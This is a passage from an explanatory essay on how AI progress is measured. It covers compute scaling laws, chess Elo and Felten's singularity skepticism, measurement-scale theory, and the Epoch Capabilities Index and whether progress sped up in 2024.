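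The evidence is uneven. The protein estimate rests on five data points, and the oil estimate comes from one company, with a general trend over time removed. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, gains of 43 points could continue for at most two tenfold increases in computing power. Software, data and expertise also improved over the same decades as hardware, so some of the gains attributed to computing power in a comparison over time may have come from them. The chess estimate of 73 points agrees fairly well with the experiments on Belle and Stockfish, in which only the computing power changed, but the three practical fields lack such a check.

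Grace's figures on factoring, the task of splitting a large number into primes, follow the same pattern. The record for the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. That is about 8 digits per doubling of computing power, though Grace could not determine how much of the growth came from hardware.

### From chess to the intelligence explosion

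In January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used the chess record to question the idea of a "singularity", a future moment when machine intelligence explodes. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which opens Felten's series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), takes the word literally, as a point where the growth rate becomes infinite. That would happen only if the doubling time kept shrinking to zero, and Felten knew of virtually nothing that grows this way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that human population once did, with its growth rising from 0.001% to 1% a year over history.

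Felten considered Moore's law the best historical comparison for ordinary exponential growth. The 18-month version he used gives a ten-billion-fold gain in fifty years, but people did not become ten billion times happier or healthier. People value computing for what it helps them do, and Felten argued that using it to improve things like health has sharply diminishing returns. In chess, hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, yet computers' ratings rose in nearly a straight line.

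Felten then asked what would follow if designing better machines were like playing chess. If a machine of intelligence I improves its successors at a rate proportional to log I, intelligence at time T grows like T log T. That is barely faster than a straight line, so there is no intelligence explosion. If the rate is proportional to I itself, growth is exponential. Felten thought diminishing returns very plausible but did not claim to know which assumption is right.

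The record of computer chess doesn't show how fast programs would improve if they redesigned themselves. The gains came from better software as well as better hardware, but people wrote the software.

Readers also objected to the scale. Elo depends on the difference between two ratings, but in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) Felten describes a system, "ExpElo", that uses their ratio. ExpElo makes identical predictions, but the same chess record is exponential when plotted on it. A player with a 400-point Elo lead is expected to score ten game points for every one the opponent scores. The 242 Elo points that Thompson, Ge and Manso found for a tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiply this ratio by about four, and a doubling of computing power multiplies it by 1.5. Even on ExpElo, then, performance grew more slowly than computing power. Felten preferred Elo because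 chess organisations had long used it to sort players into evenly spaced classes. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in intelligence.

Perfect play sets an upper limit on both scales. A player that makes a mistake in half of its games and plays the rest perfectly should score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so its rating should be no more than about 200 points lower. The computer scientist Ken Regan estimated that perfect play would rate around 3,600 points. Felten rated the best established program at about 3,400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500, so he expected the ratings to level off within a few years.

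Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions without enough support. One of his reasons, according to *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, is the work of Thompson, Ge and Manso. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds no sign that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from transistor counts. It is a weaker argument against an explosion driven by better algorithms, which could happen without more transistors.

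### Scaling laws for language models

Researchers can measure the effect of compute more precisely for language models than for weather forecasts, because they can train many models that differ only in size, data or compute. They usually compare the models' loss, a measure of prediction error. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08.

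Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, data and training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute C, the formula is

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

where C₀ is a constant and the exponent α is about 0.05. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of 3.4%. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, which is 20 doublings or about a million times as much. At the recent pace of frontier training, one doubling every 5.2 months, that takes almost nine years. At the pace of Moore's law it takes 40.

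A 3.4% reduction is small but can be useful. At a loss of 2.0, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Reducing the loss to 1.93 lowers that number to 6.9.

The 2020 formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it lets the loss approach zero. Even an ideal model could not predict every word, since a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. Later researchers therefore added a constant, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the irreducible loss, or the entropy of natural text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also gave model size and data separate terms:

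L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, E is the loss of an ideal model, the second term is the error from approximating it with a network of limited size, and the third is the error from training on a limited sample.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model that is too small cannot represent what it could otherwise learn from more data, and one that is too large for its data leaves many parameters undertrained. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended very large models and relatively little data. Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, so a developer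 with four times the compute should use roughly twice the parameters and twice the tokens.

When a developer strikes the best balance, the formula simplifies to L(C) = E + K/C^κ, where K is a constant and κ = αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34, β at 0.28 and E at 1.69, which makes κ about 0.15. Doubling the compute then cuts the reducible part of the loss, the part above E, by 10%, and halving that part takes about 90 times the compute. That is far less than a million times, but it halves a smaller quantity. A model with a loss of 2.0 is only 0.31 above E. Doubling its compute lowers the total loss by 0.03, or 1.6%, and no amount of compute could halve the total, because it can't fall below E.

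The result is very sensitive to the exponent κ. Lu uses 0.063 in an example, and at that value halving the reducible loss takes about 60,000 times the compute. Lu also derives how the loss falls over time if the yearly budget of money and energy stays constant and compute accumulates. With the same exponent and efficiency doubling every two years, Lu's formula gives a 25% reduction in the reducible loss after ten years, compared with 14% without efficiency gains.

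Researchers have no agreed explanation for these curves. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear and splits the loss into components to find which ones account for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different ranges can have different slopes. A developer extrapolating a loss curve therefore relies on the curve alone, without an accepted theory like Dennard scaling to explain it.

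### Spending compute on the answer

Developers can also use more compute each time a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. In September 2024, OpenAI published charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showing that each doubling of compute per question raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly the same number of percentage points. Lu notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formula for this kind of scaling.

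The effect of doubling computing power is easiest to calculate when the power is used for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, a second attempt nearly doubles the chance of success. Doubling from 64 attempts to 128 raises it from 47% to 72%, and doubling from 256 to 512 raises it only from 92% to 99%. How much a doubling helps therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model.

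Benchmark problems vary in difficulty, which spreads the gains over more doublings. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this in 2024 on real software faults. An openly available model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts each, where one success was enough. That is about five percentage points per doubling of attempts. Software comes with tests that can pick out the working attempt, but a correct attempt among 250 is of little use where nobody can recognise it.

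### Altman's logarithm

Altman's claim about falling prices, which Willison quoted, comes from his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. Altman also writes there that "the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the log of the resources". He means mainly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model.

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion that the universe's intelligence might double every 18 months. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each doubling of resources adds a fixed amount of intelligence rather than multiplying it. Both claims can be true only if the total doubles because more systems are running, not because each one becomes twice as intelligent.

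Chess performance rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power. The same is true of language models over a limited range, because a power law with a small exponent is nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. With the 2020 exponent, the first doubling removes 3.4% of the original loss, the tenth 2.5% and the twentieth 1.8%. But the scaling laws Altman relies on predict loss, not intelligence. His statement is exactly true if intelligence is defined as minus the logarithm of the reducible loss, but it can be false under other definitions. His claim that "arbitrary amounts of money" appear to buy continuous and predictable gains goes well beyond the evidence, because researchers have fitted the curves only over finite ranges and the supply of good data has to grow along with the compute.

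Altman responds to diminishing returns by arguing that the social and economic value of intelligence grows much faster than intelligence itself. He calls this growth "super-exponential" and sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. The algebra works if his premise is right. Suppose intelligence rises by one unit each time resources double. If value doubles with each unit, it grows in proportion to resources. If value more than doubles, each additional dollar produces more value than the last, and diminishing returns in intelligence are no reason to stop spending.

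He offers no measurements for the premise. Grace gives machine translation as an example in its favour. One more percentage point of accuracy is arguably worth much more at 90% than at 30%, because people can start to rely on the translation.

By contrast, Felten's model in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* implies that, for a single task, an AI system adds most of its value soon after it overtakes people. Suppose that people make mistakes in 5% of cases and that the system's error rate halves every year. The system adds nothing until its error rate reaches 5%, because people do the task better. A year later its error rate is 2.5%, and it has already delivered half of the improvement it can ever bring. Each later gain is smaller, so its value soon levels off. Felten acknowledged that a better solution to one task can make others easier, and that people may use more of a service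 once it improves.

Across the whole economy, how much value rises as AI systems become more intelligent depends on how many tasks they are about to take over and how much those tasks are worth. If many valuable tasks require similar levels of intelligence, value can rise much faster than intelligence for some years. Altman's claim is plausible for such a period, but neither he nor Felten measured how tasks are distributed across those levels.

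### Why smooth progress can look sudden

A task can also appear to go from impossible to routine while the loss falls smoothly. This happens most easily when the task has many steps and a single mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a 20-step task right with probability (1 − e)²⁰. Suppose e halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, which is roughly how fast the reducible loss fell in the example based on Hoffmann's formula.

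| Compute | Error per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 1% |
| 100× | 10% | 12% |
| 10,000× | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000,000× | 2.5% | 60% |

The error per step falls at a constant rate throughout. But the largest model solves most of the problems, while someone who tests the smallest on ten of them will probably see no successes and conclude that it cannot do the task. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps arise this way. When they gave language models partial credit for arithmetic answers, instead of counting only fully correct ones, abrupt improvements became gradual.

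Some jumps in ability may be real. The loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, and a skill may matter for very little of that text. If a skill affects one token in 10,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average falls by just 0.0003. A model could therefore learn such a skill abruptly without visibly bending the loss curve. A developer can predict the next model's loss fairly well and still not know which tasks the model will be able to do.

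## Can a measure of intelligence double?

Altman's logarithm and Felten's model of self-improving machines both treat intelligence as a number. People can count transistors, but they have to infer intelligence from performance, so the size of any gain depends on how they convert performance into numbers.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, set out the usual way of classifying such numbers. An ordinal scale, such as his example of mineral hardness, gives only an order. On the Mohs scale, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but diamond is several times as hard, and 9 and 50 would describe the order just as well. An interval scale also has equal steps, so a given difference means the same amount anywhere on the scale, but its zero is set by convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, at which none of the quantity is left.

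When water warms from 10 °C to 20 °C, its Celsius temperature doubles. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68 degrees, an increase of 36%. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, it is from 283 to 293, an increase of 3.5%. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and the apparent doubling comes entirely from the position of the Celsius zero. Comparisons between differences don't depend on the position of zero, so warming from 20 °C to 30 °C is as large a rise as warming from 10 °C to 20 °C on all three scales.

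Stevens distinguishes scales by which changes to the numbers leave them as useful as before. If adding a constant to every value does no harm, the scale is not a ratio scale, and if squaring every value does no harm, it is neither a ratio nor an interval scale.

Different claims about AI progress therefore need different scales. An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because it compares the gains of two periods. Saying that ability has doubled requires a ratio scale, because an interval scale only supports ratios between differences, such as a doubling of the yearly gain. On an ordinal scale, the shape of a growth curve is meaningless, because squaring the values bends a straight line upwards without changing the order of any two models.

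Stevens called counting the foremost ratio scale, and transistor counts are on that scale. He put intelligence on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales" and thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence. He was right for his purpose, which was comparing people with each other, but saying that intelligence doubles requires a defined zero.

### Benchmark scores and IQ

A benchmark score of 40% means twice as many correct answers as 20%, but not necessarily twice the ability. The same two scores can also give different rates of progress, depending on how they are expressed. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score rose from about 5% when the set came out in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The share of correct answers thus doubled a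 little over four times in 14 months, or once every 3.3 months. The share of wrong answers fell from 95% to 2.4%, halving every 2.6 months. The odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) rose about 770-fold, doubling every six weeks.

The two scores also come from different sets of problems. The first is for the original 50, and the second is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

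Scores at both ends of the scale can also be similar despite large differences in ability. A schoolchild and a mathematics graduate might both score zero on Tier 4, though the graduate knows far more mathematics. At the top, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on to solve the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. A later model could be far better at mathematics but score almost no higher.

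IQ has no such ceiling in principle, but the size of its steps is a convention. In the classic method, a tester finds the share of a reference group that scored below the test-taker, looks up the matching point on a bell curve, and rescales the curve to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who beats 97.7% of the group gets 130, and someone who beats 99.87% gets 145. The test's designers chose the bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 isn't necessarily the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. Doubling an IQ of 100 gives 200, a score that only one person in about 76 billion would reach, and there are only about eight billion people.

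### Odds of winning

Elo ratings come closer. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of player A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating would not change any of the system's predictions. Elo is therefore not a ratio scale by Stevens's test, and a player rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500.

Felten's ExpElo is the strength S = 10^(R/400) in the Bradley-Terry model, where R is a player's Elo rating and the probability that A beats B is P = S_A / (S_A + S_B). A player with zero strength loses to everyone, and doubling a player's strength, which takes about 120 Elo points, doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Bradley-Terry strength is therefore a ratio scale, and chess programs have doubled their strength on it many times.

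The doubling is in the odds of winning, which can be very different from the skill behind the win. Suppose one sprinter runs 100 metres in 10.0 seconds, another runs it in 10.2, and the faster one wins nine races out of ten. The faster sprinter has odds of nine to one but is only 1.02 times as fast. A stopwatch can confirm this for sprinters, but there is no comparable measure of skill at writing software or proving theorems, so a model that beats another in 999 programming contests out of 1,000 could be far better or only slightly but very reliably better.

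### Three models and one benchmark

The same calculation works when the opponent is a benchmark. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer 27%, 50% and 88% of its questions correctly.

| Model | Score | Odds of success | Log-odds | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 0.37 | −1.0 | 73% |
| B | 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 88% | 7.3 | +2.0 | 12% |

C is 1.76 times as good as B by score and about 7.3 times as good by odds of success. It makes about a quarter as many errors. On the scale of log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which psychologists often prefer, the ratio is undefined because B's value is zero.

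Every column puts the models in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps differ, and we can't tell from the three scores which column measures ability. C's lead over B is 1.7 times B's lead over A by score, and twice B's lead over A by log-odds. Using log-odds assumes that success rises with ability along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Two other common curves, which rise more steeply on one side than on the other, give ratios of 1.4 and 2.7. More benchmarks would help to choose a curve only if success followed the same curve on all of them, which is also an assumption.

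In August 2026, the researcher Gregory Lewis turned this into a general argument about charts of AI progress. Such a chart requires two steps, from a score to what the test measures, and from there to what people care about. Both steps preserve order fairly well, since a model that does better on a good mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. They preserve differences and ratios only if both relationships are almost exact. Sprinting speed, for instance, has an excellent unit, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Lewis makes the same objection to METR's task lengths and to the prediction error of language models, which he compares to human reaction times.

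His argument is convincing against any claim that AI has become "twice as capable" in general, but it doesn't invalidate counts of solved problems. Lewis also accepts that people can rank some gaps by size without a unit. It is reasonable to say that the gap between a chatbot of 2019 and one of 2026 is larger than the gap between two successive versions released in 2026, even if nobody can say how many times larger.

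### Are mental abilities quantities at all?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether mental abilities are quantities. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accuses researchers who design mental tests of assuming that they are and never testing the assumption. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he argues that scientists have to show that an attribute has the structure of a quantity before they can build instruments to measure it. In his view, psychologists skipped the first step with the help of Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numbers to things according to rules. Under that definition, almost any test score counts as a measurement.

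For something to be a quantity, its amounts must have an order and must also add up, so that a larger amount consists of a smaller one plus a definite remainder. For example, two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Michell points out that no theory of mental ability explains what would make one question require exactly twice the ability of another. Theories of how children's thinking develops can explain why one question is harder than another, but this only ranks the questions.

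The assumption is partly testable, even though nobody can lay two abilities end to end. Shalizi, a statistician who reviewed Michell's work, describes a theory for cases in which two things can be measured only together, such as the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests. Imagine a weak, a middling and a strong model, and an easy, a medium and a hard task. Suppose that

- the middling model does at least as well on the hard task as the weak model does on the medium one, and
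- the strong model does at least as well on the medium task as the middling model does on the easy one.

If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, these two facts give two inequalities. Adding them cancels the middling model's ability and the medium task's difficulty, so the strong model must do at least as well on the hard task as the weak model does on the easy one. If it does worse, no set of numbers for ability and difficulty can fit the results. Michell stresses that such tests are informative only where a stronger test-taker faces a harder question, because order alone determines the result in the other cases.

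Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answered an earlier version of Michell's charge. They agree that it applies to the common practice of adding up correct answers, but not to item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

odds of a correct answer = ability / difficulty

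This is the Bradley-Terry model with questions as the opponents. Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe it as a probabilistic version of the theory Michell favours. Researchers regularly compare such models with data and reject those that fit badly. A bad fit may mean that ability isn't a quantity or that some other assumption is wrong, but scientists in every field test several hypotheses together. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his charge concerned the researchers, not their models.

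He also found it odd that a better-controlled test would make a Rasch measurement less informative, when removing error makes a measurement in physics more precise. The distances in a Rasch scale come from how often weaker test-takers succeed and stronger ones fail. If luck and carelessness played no part, people would correctly answer every question up to their level and none above it, and the results would show only the order of people and questions.

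Borsboom and Mellenbergh make a good case that item response theory is ordinary science, but their defence doesn't establish the unit needed to say that ability has doubled. In the Rasch model, twice the ability means twice the odds of answering each question correctly, so a 50% chance becomes 67% and a 10% chance becomes 18%. A researcher could equally define the odds as the square of the ratio of ability to difficulty. This version fits any set of answers equally well, but the same improvement is then a 1.41-fold rise in ability, so the ratio scale, as with Elo, applies to the odds rather than to ability.

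Even this requires every question to separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply, which Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider extremely unlikely. If some questions separate them more sharply than others, the same gain in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by different factors on different questions. Questions may differ in this way in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many AI benchmarks.

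### How temperature got its unit

Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. People could feel that one thing was hotter than another, but the readings of early thermometers depended on the liquid inside. In nineteenth-century measurements, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 degrees where a mercury one read 50, although both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. People could not tell from either thermometer which liquid expanded evenly.

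Physicists solved this problem by improving instruments and theory together. Thermometers filled with different gases agreed much better than those filled with different liquids. In the middle of the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through an ideal heat engine instead of any particular substance. He set the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat such an engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives off at the lower. This gave "twice as hot" a physical meaning. An ideal engine running between 400 and 200 kelvins, for example, gives off half the heat it takes in.

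Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point to temperature, the metre and horsepower as scales that began with an agreed convention, and see no reason in principle why mental abilities could not have one too. Lewis takes the analogy seriously but is less hopeful. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differed by a few degrees, whereas some measures of AI rise in a straight line and others exponentially, and AI has hardly any fixed points comparable to the melting point of ice. Making ratios of temperatures meaningful also required a theory of heat, not just better thermometers, and AI has no accepted equivalent of that theory.

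### Formal proposals

Several researchers have tried to define a unit directly. Romero and colleagues use people. They express the difficulty of a question through p, the share of the world's population that could answer it:

level = −log_B(p)

Romero and colleagues rate questions on a logarithmic scale by how few people can answer them. With base B = 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. They rate 18 kinds of ability and knowledge separately. Since no test covers the whole world, they ask language models to extrapolate from existing groups of test-takers. They treat the result as a ratio scale, but a system that moves from level 2 to level 4 has doubled only in the logarithm of rarity. The scale also ends just below level 10, where only one person on Earth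 can answer the question.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, leave people out altogether. They start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is any computable task that gives out rewards. An agent's intelligence is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) · V

where the sum runs over all such environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in each, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

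Their formula scores an agent by its average reward. The score is zero for an agent that never earns anything, and its maximum is the score of a theoretical agent called AIXI, so an agent more than halfway to the maximum could never double its score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the simplest problems dominate the sum and that the formula contains no real measure of difficulty. The program lengths also depend on the choice of reference computer (roughly, the programming language), which *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls highly nontrivial. Changing the reference computer can change the ratio between two agents' scores. No one can compute K in general, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that the measure is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for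 testing real systems directly.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with a computable quantity that also counts running time. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, builds a test on that quantity. A language model invents a rule, such as the first letters of the chemical elements in order. The model under test sees the start of the resulting sequence (H, H, L, B, B, C) and has to give the next five terms. The difficulty of a question is

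difficulty = bits in the cheapest hint + log₂(number of tokens needed to apply it)

where a small reference model sets the price of a hint by how predictable it finds the wording. If the cheapest hint costs 20 bits and the reference model needs 1,024 tokens to apply it, the difficulty is 30 bits. That corresponds to a blind search of 2³⁰, or about a billion, steps. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it solves half of the questions.

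This makes search effort countable and removes the ceiling, because the method can produce questions that no current model can solve but whose answers are known. It also ranks models and questions sensibly. Across 12 models and 51 questions, harder questions had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. But a rank correlation is evidence only about order, so it doesn't support Hernández-Orallo's claim of a ratio scale.

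On a ratio scale, changing the reference model should multiply every value by the same factor, so the ratio between any two models should stay the same. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with other reference models. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, the fitted curves put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at about 77, a ratio of 2.1. With Phi-4-reasoning, they are at about 152 and 98, a ratio of 1.5. This doesn't refute the claim of a ratio scale, because the two references approved partly different questions and the samples are small. For now, though, whether one model is "twice as able" as another depends on the reference model.

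Even a perfect measure of intelligence would leave a choice of unit. Each additional bit doubles the search effort, so when a model goes from 80 bits to 160, its bits double but the search it can replace grows by a factor of 2⁸⁰. Hernández-Orallo measures ability in bits. If ability were measured in search effort instead, each extra bit would count as a doubling, and progress that is linear in bits would be exponential.

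### Money as a unit

The revenue of AI companies has doubled, and measuring this takes no theory of intelligence because dollars are a ratio scale. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current revenue projected over a year, at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, which means it doubled about every seven months. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put the figure at more than $40 billion in August 2026. A month and a half later, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* reported nearly $70 billion, but cited unnamed sources.

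Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI progress, because people care about them directly. They are still a poor measure of what a model can do. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July, which was about 1.6 times OpenAI's mid-August figure, but this does not mean that Anthropic's models were 1.6 times as capable.

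Revenue is price multiplied by the amount sold, and both can change while the model stays the same. Sales of an existing model grow when more companies connect it to their software or when employees learn what to use it for. Competition lowers revenue by pushing prices down. When the price of a fixed capability falls 13-fold in a year, as Emberson and Roodman found, a developer has to sell 13 times as much of it to keep its revenue level. If Altman is right that the value of intelligence grows much faster than intelligence itself, revenue could double after a small improvement. Revenue also excludes the value of whatever developers give away. A free open-weight model that matches last year's best paid one may earn its developer almost nothing.

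## What does a combined benchmark index show about the pace?

A single benchmark can track AI for only a few years before the best models score too close to 100% to tell apart. Epoch AI therefore combines several dozen benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, and the main dispute is whether that rate is faster than before.

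### How the index joins benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%. A benchmark with a larger slope separates models more sharply. With a slope of 2, the same two models would score 12% and 98%. This method resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

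The equation lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. A third model took both and scored 73% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. This third model is therefore one unit above the easy benchmark and two below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units above the easy one. X is two units above the easy benchmark and Y is one below the hard one, so X and Y are at the same level.

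Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the numbers together by searching for the values that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend over time.

The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI later rescaled the numbers for the public index.

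| Model | Release | Original scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the original scale and 19% above it on the ECI, so neither percentage is meaningful. Comparisons between differences are much more consistent between the two scales. On the original scale, o1 is 65% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and on the ECI it is 68% of the way. (These two figures would match exactly if Epoch AI had only rescaled the numbers, but it also updates the data.) ECI points therefore form an interval scale at best, like degrees Celsius.

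One number also can't describe everything a model does. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The weighting is partly arbitrary too, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make the fit count it twice.

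### The trend and what sustains it

Epoch AI's estimates of the recent pace differ slightly depending on the period covered. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, gives about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later estimate, with data to the beginning of September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released a few days after those data end, scored 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, a rate of about 16 points a year.

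OpenAI keeps its own version of the index. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14. Most of this difference may come from the choice of period, because Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra give nearly the same rate as OpenAI's.

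A point on the index has no obvious meaning, so Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in jumps between familiar models. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 24 points. At 15 points a year, the best models gain that much about every 19 months.

The inputs behind this straight line have grown exponentially. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models and found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute F:

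C = k · ln F + b

Here b is the quality of the algorithms. The average value of k was 0.168, so each doubling of training compute added about 0.12 units on the original scale, or nearly 3 ECI points. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, which adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units. Better algorithms added about 0.30 units a year. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured for the best models over the whole period. The method partly guarantees this match, because they calculated b from what compute did not explain. The value of k is also uncertain, because it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families.

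By these estimates, about half of the yearly gain comes from using more compute. If training compute doubled only every two years, the pace of Moore's law, and algorithms improved as before, the index would rise about 8 points a year. A steady slope can depend on inputs that grow faster every year, as it does with transistor counts, so it doesn't show that progress sustains itself.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

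Ho and colleagues also looked for a bend in the trend by fitting two straight lines that met at whichever date best fit the data. That date was April 2024. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year before the bend and 0.69 units a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. Ho and colleagues connect the faster progress with reasoning models, since every model that set a new record after October 2024 was one. The dates match only loosely, because OpenAI released the first reasoning model about five months after the bend.

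Fitting two lines to noisy data often produces a bend by chance. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope at least doubled, and the real data fell just short of that. They recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for closer study. The evidence for an acceleration has since become somewhat stronger, because the index has kept rising at close to the faster rate for another year.

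Epoch AI compared the result with three other measures. Two of them, a version of the index with only mathematics benchmarks and METR's task lengths, accelerated in 2024. The third, a single benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

Gregory Lewis thinks a change in the benchmarks could explain the bend. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as large as older ones, or about twice as large without regularisation, which penalises large values in the fit.

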